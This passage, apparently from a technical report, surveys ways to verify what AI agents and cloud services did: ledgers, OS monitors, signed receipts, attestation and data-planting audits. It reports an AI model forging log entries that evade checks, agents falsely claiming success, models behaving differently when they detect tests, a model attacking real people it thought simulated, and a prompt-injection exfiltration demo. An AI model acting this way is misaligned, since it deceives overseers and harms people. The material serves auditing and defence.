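A harness could send the model the same false result that it writes in its log, so the ledger's record of model traffic would match the log. Dai and colleagues created this case by changing a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The other part of the ledger revealed the change because it held the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends to indicate success or failure. This check caught all 11 false results and raised no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

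The exit code helps only if the false report is about success or failure. The last tool's output never goes to the model, so if a harness changes a name or an amount in it, the ledger contains nothing to compare it with.

The researchers also gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used new text but succeeded in all 35 that repeated something genuine, because each repeated sentence matched an item in the ledger. A stricter rule, which lets each item in the ledger account for only one entry in the log, stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 honest logs from cline, one of the harnesses.

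The sandbox's operator could rewrite the ledger. One defense is to compare the ledger with the model provider's own copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one was identical to the ledger's. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned only 426 of 584 calls, all of which matched. This check works because the provider and the operator are different companies. It wouldn't work if a vendor ran an agent in its own cloud on its own model, because the vendor would control both copies.

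For checking privacy claims, the ledger's main gap is that it can miss which files a script reads. It contains a file's text if the harness sends that text to the model, and it records changes to files. If the clinic's agent ran a script that opened every patient record and returned only the number of patients over 65, the ledger would show the script starting and the number it returned, but not which records it opened.

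### Commands that change before they run

A record of the model's requests can also differ from what the computer did, even if nobody falsifies anything. A command passes through several programs between the model and the program that runs it, and any of them can change it. For instance, if a model writes `console.log("test")` and a program along the way removes the quotation marks, the command becomes `console.log(test)`, which refers to a variable named `test` instead of the text "test".

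In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often commands change before they reach the program that runs them. They collected 47,828 commands from the everyday work of six developers on Windows and replayed each one, replacing that program with one that only reported what it received. Claude Code's Bash tool, which runs commands through a text interface called a shell, changed 12 percent of the commands that contained code, backslashes or long text. It changed no others, so the rate for all its commands was just under 3 percent.

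Many of these changes produced no error message. When the tool merged pairs of backslashes, which programmers use to mark special characters, the wrong command ran without a reported error about four times out of five. The problem depends on how a harness starts the shell. On Linux, commands that a harness passed directly to the shell arrived unchanged in every one of more than 160,000 calls.

Yang and colleagues also asked 13 models to save their work with a message containing quotation marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but the message arrived intact in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs the agent then reported success. Such a report is false, but a log of the agent's requests would seem to confirm it, because the agent had requested the right action.

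Changes to a tool's input can also affect where data ends up. Of 22 servers that offer tools under the Model Context Protocol, 10 changed at least one test input. When one of them received the filename `a:b` on Windows, it wrote the text into a hidden part of a file called `a` and reported success. An auditor checking where an agent had saved a patient's details could look for the file named in the log and not find it.

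To learn which command ran, the auditor needs a record from the system that received it, such as the operating system's log of each program started and its exact arguments.

### Monitors in the operating system

An agent must rely on the computer's operating system to open files, start programs and make network connections. A monitor at this level can therefore record activity that a harness leaves out, including the files that a script opens.

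*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring tool built with eBPF, a technology for running small, restricted programs inside the operating system's core. The tool records which files and connections an agent's programs open. It also captures the agent's exchanges with the model once the computer's encryption library has decrypted them, so it needs no proxy or change to the agent.

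The two kinds of record are hard to connect. The operating system records a file being opened in the same way whether the user requested it or a malicious web page prompted it. AgentSight links an event to a model's reply if the event came from a program the agent started, happened within a fraction of a second of the reply, or involved a file or command named in the reply. Another language model then checks the combined record for actions that don't fit the task.

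In one demonstration, a coding agent followed instructions hidden on a web page. It read the computer's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, using a command that looked like an ordinary step in building the program. AgentSight captured the whole sequence, and the reviewing model identified it as an attack. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the reviewing model misses attacks or flags harmless work.

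Timing is a weak clue if several agents are working at once. *AgentLoupe* (2026) instead uses a method similar to taint tracking in phone apps. When it captures an exchange with a model, it creates a label inside the operating system, and the label travels with the files and other resources the agent touches.

Both monitors run on the same computer as the agent, so an agent with full control of that computer might be able to switch them off. Decrypted text can be captured only if the agent uses an encryption library that the monitor recognizes. If a program uses its own encryption code, the monitor can still record the connection but not its contents.

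### Receipts signed by the services an agent uses

An operating-system monitor is no help to a customer whose agent runs in a vendor's cloud, because the vendor controls the computer. But the agent still has to contact other companies' services to send an email or book a hotel, and those services could keep records for the customer.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that services issue signed receipts for the requests they carry out for agents. In this system, called Sello, the agent presents a digital pass that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out the request, writes a short receipt, encrypts it with that key and signs the result. It then adds the receipt to a public log that is designed to reveal any later changes. The owner finds the receipts in the log, checks their signatures and decrypts the contents. Neither the agent nor its vendor has the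 service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt.

If an agent emailed a document and left this out of its report, the mail service's receipt would reveal the email. The receipt contains a hash of the request instead of its text, so the owner could use it to confirm a suspected request but not to read an unknown one. Each receipt takes about half a millisecond to create and is less than half a kilobyte.

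In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent, called the harness, signs a receipt for every tool call. Because the signer is the harness, not the model, the receipts can show that a model invented a tool's result, but they can't expose a dishonest harness. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses signed checkpoints to reveal later changes to a log, but the log's entries come from the harness, so it has a similar limit.

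Receipts from services still can't support the claim that an agent contacted nobody else, because a service that doesn't take part issues none. The public log's operator could also withhold receipts, returning only 10 of 20, and those 10 would pass every check. Figuera suggests publishing receipts in several independent logs, or having the owner download an entire log and search it. The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption of Sello in 2026 at zero.

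### The cost of keeping everything

Recording an agent's work adds little computing overhead. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9 percent, and the proxy that Dai and colleagues used added about a millisecond to each model call. Their ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the harnesses' own logs, mostly because some harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the ledger kept each rewrite. The content the ledger needs takes up 1.08 times as much space as those logs.

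Privacy is the larger drawback. A full ledger of the clinic's agent would contain all 200 patient letters, so the clinic would have a second copy to protect. An operating-system monitor can collect even more, such as the text of unrelated conversations with a model. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), which proposes another way of recording the evidence behind an agent's claims, warns that its logs can retain sensitive content and identifiers that someone could link. It calls for restricting access, collecting less data and limiting how long it is kept.

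These measures can weaken the audit. If the clinic keeps only a hash of each file, an auditor can't check whether the file named a patient. Limited retention is safer for patients, but it leaves nothing to check if a dispute arises a year later.

The database that holds Dai and colleagues' ledger blocks changes and deletions, which protects the evidence but conflicts with a promise to delete a patient's data on request. An operator could encrypt each patient's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the patient asks for deletion. The hash chain would still verify if it covered the encrypted text, but nobody could read those entries again.

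One compromise is to keep the record of events longer than the contents. The clinic could keep a list of connections, programs and file names for a year, but delete the text of the letters after a month. The list would be enough to check which services the agent contacted. An auditor who wanted to compare the wording of the two logs would have to do so within the month.

### Software that recognizes a test

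An accurate log can still mislead if the software behaves differently during testing. Phone apps that detect a modified phone are a minor example, and the best-known case involved cars.

Regulators traditionally measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads. Researchers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them, in one case from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had met the limit at a laboratory run by California's air regulator.

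For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency published a notice explaining that the cars' software recognized laboratory tests from information such as the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, for example, the wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers. The software ran the emission controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

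The laboratory's instruments correctly measured what the cars emitted there, but it was a mistake to assume that the cars would emit the same on the road.

AI models now often recognize that they are being tested and speculate about the test's purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that such awareness was almost absent from Chinese models until recently, but within a few months became nearly as common as in American models.

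A model may suspect that a task is a test, say so, and then do it as usual, whereas Volkswagen's software was written to cheat. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic has examined models' internal computations for a link between suspecting a test and behaving differently. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema points out that these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

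In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, telling Claude Fable 5.2 in one sentence that its task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior reduced its cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick test of one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. An auditor therefore can't just assume that agents behave better in tests and adjust the results accordingly.

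Models can also wrongly believe that a situation is simulated. During a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. An agent that mistakes real patient records for test data could likewise be careless with them. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss bad behavior just because the model thought the situation was simulated.

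More realistic tests help, but measuring behavior in ordinary use, which is how Volkswagen was exposed, is a more direct remedy. The clinic could keep its logging proxy running whenever the agent handles real letters, not just during a trial, so that the agent would have no separate test to recognize. If the agent behaved well because it knew about the proxy, the clinic would still get the behavior it wanted as long as the proxy stayed in place.

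AI companies have begun to do something similar. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulations of real use and monitoring of the agents its staff use, alongside fixed tests. The monitor is commonly another language model that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning, or both. But in AISI's tests of new models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). A log of the agent's connections and opened files does not depend on what the agent writes in its reasoning.

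Full logs of ordinary use contain real people's data, so they pose a greater privacy risk than logs of a test with invented patients. The clinic could log every connection but keep the full text of only a random sample of letters. It could still check every recipient, but its claims about what the agent sent would be based on the sample.

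## Remote attestation of the code that ran

The clinic's log can't show what the model provider does with the letters, so the clinic normally has to trust any promise the provider makes not to store them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the company's system in 2024, explains that such promises are hard to check because a new version of a cloud service could start logging prompts, even by accident, and outside researchers would have no way to notice.

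Remote attestation lets a customer check which software is running on someone else's computer before sending it data. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of it. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that no outside software can read, so even the machine's administrators shouldn't be able to read it.

### How an attestation works

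Suppose the model provider publishes the code of its server program, runs that program in a TEE, and says that it does not store prompts. Based on the description by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the clinic's software could check the server like this:

1. As the server starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the program itself. Together these hashes form the measurement, *m*. Changing a single character of the code would change *m*.
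2. The program creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, *k*, but the private key that decrypts it never leaves the TEE.
3. The clinic's software sends a nonce, *n*, which is a random number it has not used before.
4. The processor signs a report containing *m*, *n* and a hash of *k*. Its signing key comes from a secret built into the chip, and the chip maker has issued a certificate for that key.
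5. The clinic's software checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that the report contains *n*, and compares *m* with the measurement of the published code.
6. If everything matches, the software encrypts the letters with *k* and sends them. If anything doesn't, it sends nothing.

Each check prevents a different deception. Without the certificate, the provider could forge the report on an ordinary computer. Without the nonce, it could reuse an old report. Without *k* in the report, it could get a genuine report from a TEE but receive the letters on another machine.

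### Reproducible builds and release logs

A measurement is only a number, so to find out which code it stands for, somebody has to build the program from the published source code, compute its hash, and compare that hash with the measurement. This often fails because building the same code twice can produce slightly different files, for example when the build tool inserts the date. A reproducible build avoids this problem by producing exactly the same file every time.

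The clinic doesn't have to rebuild the program itself, because everyone who rebuilds it honestly will get the same measurement. Trask and colleagues point out that a single published mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because their code is secret, so customers have to trust the chip maker for those.

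Reproducible builds alone don't stop a provider from preparing a special version for one customer. The provider could tell the clinic's software to accept a new measurement and call it an urgent update. A public release log makes this much riskier. The provider has to enter every version's measurement in the log, nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, and customers' software rejects unlisted versions. Everyone could then see the entry for the clinic's special version, although somebody still has to look at the log and examine the software behind each entry.

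### What a valid attestation shows about "your prompts are not stored"

Suppose the clinic's check succeeds, and independent programmers have read the published code without finding anything that stores prompts. There are still several ways in which somebody could end up with a copy of a letter:

| How a copy could be made | What the clinic knows |
|---|---|
| The provider secretly runs a different program | Ruled out for this connection, if the hardware is sound |
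| The published program saves the letter | Ruled out, if the reviewers understood the code correctly |
| An administrator logs in and copies it | Ruled out only if the attested software allows no remote login |
| The program includes part of it in an error message | Depends on which messages the code lets out of the TEE |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in the program | Not ruled out, because the measurement stays the same |
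| The program passes the letter to another service | Unknown, because the attestation does not cover that service |
| Clinic staff also paste it into the provider's ordinary chatbot | Unknown, because that is a different system |

An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code behaves well. A program that saved every letter would receive an equally valid attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the same distinction to an AI model that scores grant applications. Attestation can show an applicant that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on the unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

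The clinic's evidence therefore supports only the claim that the program that received these letters had no function for storing them. The clinic still can't tell whether the provider keeps its general promise, which also covers other customers and products. But the narrower claim is about what did not happen on a server the clinic doesn't own, and recorded traffic could never support a claim like that.

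### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it. Apple says these servers delete the user's data after returning the response. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging. They discard the encryption keys for their data storage at every restart, so nobody can read anything left there.

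Apple promised to publish the software image of every version that handles users' requests, along with tools for running it on a Mac. Researchers can therefore examine the same program that the servers run. But Apple publishes only part of the source code, so researchers have to examine most of the program in compiled form, which is much harder to read.

Apple may also take up to 90 days after logging a version to publish its image. During that time, devices can send data to software that no outsider has examined. If researchers later found a problem, the log entry would remain as evidence, but devices would already have sent their data.

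Apple originally ran the system only on its own chips, so the company that operated the service also vouched for the hardware. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centers, on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips, with a Google security chip. The attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised must rely on hardware from at least two independent makers. Apple still controls the software. It said it would phase in all the protections over the summer.

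### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption prevents its owner, Meta, from reading messages, but an AI model can't summarize a message without reading it. Meta therefore runs the models for features such as message summaries and writing suggestions in TEEs, using AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes the system. The app runs the checks in the clinic example and requires proof that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has logged the software. The servers keep no conversation history, so the app resends the earlier messages with each request.

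Outsiders can inspect less of Meta's system than of Apple's. Meta promises to release the programs to "eligible researchers" but keeps the AI models and their standing instructions private. The models contain no executable code, so they could not by themselves copy messages to a disk. Cloudflare's log is a simple list without the mathematical structure that would let outsiders check that nobody has removed an entry, so they have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly.

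Users can check some of the system's behavior themselves by turning on reports, which are off by default. WhatsApp then records what it sent to Private Processing, what came back, and the attestation for each server involved.

Web search is the main exception to the system's privacy. If a question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. A user who asks about a friend's diagnosis could reveal it this way. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each request to five queries, does not link queries to the user's identity, and lets users see the queries or turn search off. But five queries can hold 500 characters, which is enough for a whole message, and the private models and instructions determine what goes into them. In its description of possible attacks, Meta nevertheless states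 that features built on the system "do not share any data with anyone else", which contradicts its own section on web search.

Two security firms audited the system for Meta. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious, that the firm found before launch. In two cases, the servers loaded data that the measurement did not cover. A malicious insider could have used this data to access messages while the attestation remained valid.

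The original design also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could have reused its attestation indefinitely to make a fake server look genuine. To check that the processor's firmware had the latest security updates, the app relied on the firmware's own statement, although AMD's certificate contained the same information in a form that compromised firmware could not forge.

Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partially, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits considers the idea of TEEs sound but expects other companies to make similar mistakes. It found that outsiders still had difficulty reproducing the software images exactly.

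The other auditor, NCC Group (2025), mainly read source code and reported 21 issues, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. These audits are the best evidence that the code behaved as Meta described, but they cover only the versions the auditors saw. Meta updates the basic server image about once a week, and an attestation can show that a server runs this week's version but not that anyone has audited it.

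### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's system also lets phones use larger AI models in data centers, and aims to keep data as private as if the phone had processed it. Google runs part of the system in TEEs on AMD processors. The large language models run on Google's own AI chips, on a platform with protections that Google describes as "comparable to a typical TEE". Users of these models therefore depend on hardware that Google both designs and operates.

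NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of "selected aspects" of the system. This is a more modest claim than the one in InfoQ (2025), which reported that NCC Group had confirmed that the design meets privacy and security guidelines. The firm examined the overall architecture and then some components in detail, including the relay that hides users' internet addresses. It considers its coverage reasonable overall but notes gaps in its coverage of several components, including the attestation and encryption between the servers that receive requests and those that run the models. Google has published the code of the library that sets up the encrypted sessions, so outsiders can inspect that part.

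### Services without attestation

The standard consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot apparently offer no comparable check as of late 2026. Before sending a prompt, users can't verify which software will receive it, so they need other evidence for the companies' promises about storage.

The technology is available for some business uses. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs language models in TEEs and publishes which versions of the model, software and instructions it allows. Anthropic has published a design for running its models in TEEs, but this doesn't show whether the chatbot people use runs that way.

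### Attesting a whole agent

An AI agent is harder to attest than a chatbot because its behavior depends on components from several companies. A firm might use one company's agent, another's language model and a third's document search to analyze its employees' records. An attestation of the agent's code alone would not show which model had processed the records.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system built to cover all these components. Omega runs several agents in one TEE, connected to a graphics chip that also protects its data. The customer first checks the platform's attestation. For each task, Omega then returns a shorter report covering the agent's code, the model, any modifications to it, the rules for the agent, the customer's input and the result.

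Omega also checks each attempt by the agent to call a tool or contact another agent. Software outside the agent's control compares the request with the rules, allows or blocks it, and logs the decision. The rules can limit which tools an agent uses, what data it puts in a request and how often it makes one. In the earlier coding tests, the logs kept outside the harness were only as trustworthy as whoever ran the logging software. With Omega, a customer can check which program wrote the log, even if the agent's vendor runs the computer.

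In tests on web tasks, each step took on average 7 percent longer with Omega than in ordinary virtual machines, and 36 percent longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation. These figures exclude the time needed to compute measurements. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, but Omega can reuse most of these results. Attesting the input and output of a task added about 0.2 seconds.

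The tested prototype lacked two planned protections, the hardware barrier between the agents and Omega's own software and the measurement of each layer at startup. Bodea and colleagues estimate the barrier would add almost no delay, but nobody has yet measured the complete system's performance. They also used a theorem prover to verify the attestation procedure. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestations are genuine, and it covers the design but not the prototype's code.

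A report can be valid even when the customer's rules are flawed. If a customer wants to limit an agent to one purchase but misspells the purchasing tool's name in the rule that counts calls, the count stays at zero and the agent can make any number of purchases. The report would still correctly show that Omega enforced the customer's rules. Omega also can't protect data once an approved request has sent it to an outside service.

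### Proving that a safety check ran

Many developers say that their agents have guardrails, programs that check an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and block unsafe ones. A user who talks to such an agent through a messaging app can't tell whether the guardrails exist. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for developers to prove that they do without revealing how their agents work.

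The developer puts the guardrail in a public program that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. A TEE loads and measures this program, which then loads the private agent. When a user sends a message *x* and receives a response *r*, the TEE signs the program's measurement together with Hash(*x*, *r*). The user compares the measurement with that of the public code and recomputes the hash from *x* and *r*. If both match, the program produced *r* in response to *x*.

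Jin, Duan and colleagues tried the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 tests, the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100, and the user's check detected every change. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25 to 38 percent slower. The paper gives an average of 34 percent, but the simple average of its four measurements is 30 percent. Signing took about a tenth of a second.

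The cost of the computer rose more sharply because the TEE needed a machine with more memory. The price went from $0.0104 to $0.192 an hour, or from about $7.50 to $138 for a month of continuous use. That is 18.5 times as much, but still affordable for a business.

The researchers warn against advertising the result as proof of safety. In their tests, one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe content. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets harmful responses past it. If the public program has a flaw, the private agent might be able to bypass the guardrail altogether.

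In the experiment, the program in the TEE also relied on an outside service, OpenRouter, to run Llama Guard. It sent OpenRouter text and received a verdict. The attestation shows that the program requested a verdict and followed its rules for handling it, but not that OpenRouter used the right model. Jin, Duan and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

The proof also doesn't keep a conversation private, so a valid proof doesn't mean that it is safe to tell the agent secrets. The system assumes that the developer can read the messages, and in the tests, OpenRouter and the company behind the agent's language model also received text.

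### Zero-knowledge proofs and spot checks

Attestation requires trusting a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof instead lets a provider prove mathematically that it calculated an answer correctly from a particular model and input, without revealing the model. The provider first publishes a hash or similar fingerprint of the model. If it then used a cheaper model, it could not in practice produce a valid proof.

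These proofs are far too slow for ordinary use. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs up to 15 minutes of extra work for a single token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 75 hours. Leading models are probably much larger.

Their system, AFTUNE, checks samples of the work instead. A language model processes text in a series of layers, which AFTUNE divides into blocks. While the model runs on ordinary hardware, the provider saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer later picks some blocks at random. A TEE repeats the calculation for those blocks and compares the results with the saved numbers, allowing for small rounding differences.

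As with repeated test sessions of an app, the chance of catching a problem grows with the number of checks. If 5 percent of the blocks contain errors, 10 checks have a 40 percent chance of finding one, and it takes 59 to reach 95 percent. A provider that replaced the entire model would probably fail the first check, because almost every block would be wrong.

| Method | What it shows | Who or what the customer trusts | Cost |
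|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Which code the server loaded | The chip maker and whoever has physical access to the server | 7 to 38 percent more time in the agent tests |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The answer came from the stated model and input | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Up to 15 minutes per token |
| AFTUNE's spot checks | The sampled calculations were correct | The TEE that repeats them | Modest extra work, plus storage for intermediate results |

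Zero-knowledge proofs and spot checks can help a customer who suspects that a provider is substituting a cheaper model. They can't show whether the provider keeps a promise not to store prompts, because it can calculate an answer correctly and still keep a copy of the prompt. AFTUNE makes that promise harder to keep, since the provider has to save intermediate results derived from the customer's text until the customer has had time to check them. Of the three methods, only attestation can provide evidence about what else the server's program could do with a prompt.

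### Trust in whoever runs the servers

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report forging attestations using physical access to servers. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for their TEEs, so customers have to trust the company that runs the data center.

The researchers who forged attestations did not need a chip maker's help, which weakens a common argument for TEEs. Trask and colleagues write that an operator would have to collude with the chip maker to break a TEE's guarantees, and Meta makes a similar assumption about WhatsApp's system. Attestation still protects well against hackers without physical access, curious administrators and quiet changes to the software, but it is much weaker against a company willing to tamper with its own servers.

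Trask and colleagues' own pilot shows why the operator can matter. Outside organizations used secret prompts to test a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a TEE meant to hide the prompts from Google. But the TEE ran in Google's cloud, so Google had physical control of the hardware. Google has little reason to break into its own servers to read test questions, but the arrangement would be less reassuring if the prompts were worth more.

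Operators can make physical attacks less useful. A customer's software can accept only processors known to be in secure data centers, and Meta now logs the identities of the machines it authorizes. Apple keeps a permanent public record of the Google Cloud hardware it uses. Apple and WhatsApp also send requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address. An attacker who compromised one server would receive only some requests and could not easily direct a particular person's requests to it.

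Dividing responsibility between companies also helps. In the part of Apple's system that runs in Google's data centers, Google controls the buildings and Apple controls the software, so neither has complete control. The clinic could similarly prefer a provider that runs its models on another company's servers.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems in use, and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a state-level operator determined to defeat it.

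## Checking claims about storage, sharing and deletion on company servers

Few services let users verify their server software by attestation, so outsiders usually have to check promises about storage and sharing indirectly. They can plant unique data and see where it turns up, ask the company for its records, or look for signs that somebody used the data. These tests can catch a company breaking a promise but rarely show that it kept one. Regulators and courts can learn more by demanding internal records.

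### Planting data and asking for it back

Suppose the developer of the recipe app promises never to give users' email addresses to anyone else. A tester creates an address with a long random name and gives it only to this app. If a car dealer then sends an advertisement to that address, this is strong evidence that the developer broke the promise, because nobody could have guessed the address. It isn't proof, since a hacker might have stolen the app's database. The email provider might also have leaked the address, so the tester creates a second one there and gives it to nobody. If both addresses receive advertising, the provider is the more likely source.

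An empty inbox is much weaker evidence. An advertising network may use the address only to match the user with its existing records, without sending any mail. To detect more kinds of use, the tester can plant other data, such as a document with a link to the tester's own server. The server would log any visit, though the visitor might only be a program that scans links for viruses.

The tester can also ask the developer for the data. EU law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, and many companies offer this elsewhere too. Since the tester knows what the app sent, they can compare it with the reply. If the developer claims not to store locations but returns last month's coordinates, the reply contradicts the claim. If the coordinates are missing, the developer may never have stored them, may have deleted them, or may have left them out of the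 reply. Because the reply is another self-description, data that appears in it is stronger evidence of storage than missing data is evidence that nothing was stored.

### What advertisers' bids showed about Amazon Echo

*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) used access requests and a less direct test to find out what Amazon did with the commands people gave to Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo speakers. The traffic was encrypted, and almost all of it went to Amazon. Of 450 skills, which are the Echo's third-party apps, 446 contacted Amazon and only 31 contacted a third party. Any further sharing would have happened between servers, so it wouldn't appear in a recording of the speaker's traffic.

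The researchers invented nine people with different interests, such as pets, dating or fashion. Each had a separate Echo, Amazon account and internet address. For each person, they installed 50 popular skills from one category and had a computer voice speak the skills' sample commands. A tenth account, the control, had an Echo but no skills.

They chose 200 popular websites where advertisers bid for each advertising space through the visitor's browser, which lets a researcher read the bids. Advertisers tend to bid more for a visitor whose interests they know. The researchers logged a browser in to each of the ten accounts and visited the sites with all of them at the same time, 6 times before speaking to the Echos and 25 times afterwards.

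Installing the skills made no discernible difference to the bids. After the spoken commands, the median bid for each invented person was about two to five times the control's, and the increase was statistically significant for six of the nine. Each interest had only one account, so a quirk of that account could have affected all 25 visits. But the accounts had attracted similar bids until the researchers used the speakers, so the commands are the most likely cause.

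The paper's abstract reports bids up to 30 times higher. That figure compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the control's average bid, and the health and fitness account was not among the six with a significant increase. The figure shows that a few advertisers bid a lot for one invented person, not that using an Echo typically makes someone 30 times as valuable to advertisers.

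The files Amazon supplied in response to the access requests listed advertising interests for only three of the ten accounts. Some of these interests matched the account's theme, such as "Fashion" for the fashion account. But five of the six accounts with significantly higher bids had no listed interests. In reply to a later request, Amazon left out the advertising-interest file for five accounts, and it did not supply the missing files when the researchers asked again. An outsider can't tell whether the files were incomplete or something else had raised the bids.

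Amazon told The Verge that many of the conclusions in the study by Iqbal and colleagues rested on "inaccurate inferences or speculation" and that it does not share Alexa requests with advertising networks, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo voice data used for ad targeting, researchers say*. IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit alleges Amazon's Alexa uses voice commands to send targeted ads* (2022) reports that Amazon did confirm it uses customers' commands to select ads. Iqbal and colleagues had not found this use clearly stated in Amazon's policies, and Amazon added it to its Alexa privacy pages after they released their study.

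The evidence for sharing is weaker. Iqbal and colleagues found that 41 companies matched their cookies with Amazon's, which helps two companies recognize the same person. These partners bid more than other advertisers for most of the accounts. But their average bid was also about three times that of other advertisers for the control account, whose owner had never used a skill. Amazon could also have selected the advertisements itself without telling advertisers what anyone had said. The study supports the claim that Amazon used the commands for advertising, but doesn't show whether Amazon shared them.

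### Why a deletion promise is hard to confirm

If a company tells a user that it has deleted their recordings, it is claiming that no copy remains on any of its computers. The user sees the same empty list whether or not a copy remains, so Zhao's proof about an agent's missing email applies here too.

A company can keep copies of deleted data without any intent to deceive. Companies routinely back up their databases, and removing one person's data from an old backup is awkward, so many let the whole backup expire instead. Other copies may remain in error logs, in an analytics database or with a service provider. A more careful deletion promise would include separate deadlines for the main systems and for backups.

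Companies may also keep data they derived from the original. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Amazon Echo Studio*, someone who orders a pregnancy test through Alexa can delete the recording, but Amazon keeps the record of the purchase. A promise to delete voice recordings could then be true and still mislead a customer who wanted the purchase record deleted too.

An auditor with access to the servers can better test a deletion promise by planting a distinctive record, deleting it the way a customer would, and searching the company's databases, logs and backups for it after the promised deadline. A surviving copy contradicts the promise. Finding no copy supports the promise only for the systems searched, so the auditor also needs a complete list of where the company stores data.

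### Data that a model has learned from

Deleting a photo does not change an AI model that the company has already trained on it. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a record's influence from a model. The most thorough method is to train the model again without the record. Other methods take less computation and adjust the existing model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

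Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that a company can't prove unlearning by showing someone the weights. A common training method takes a small batch of *b* records at each step. For each record *i* it calculates a gradient, *g*<sub>i</sub>, which indicates how changing the weights would affect the model's error on that record. It then changes the weights, *w*, using the average:

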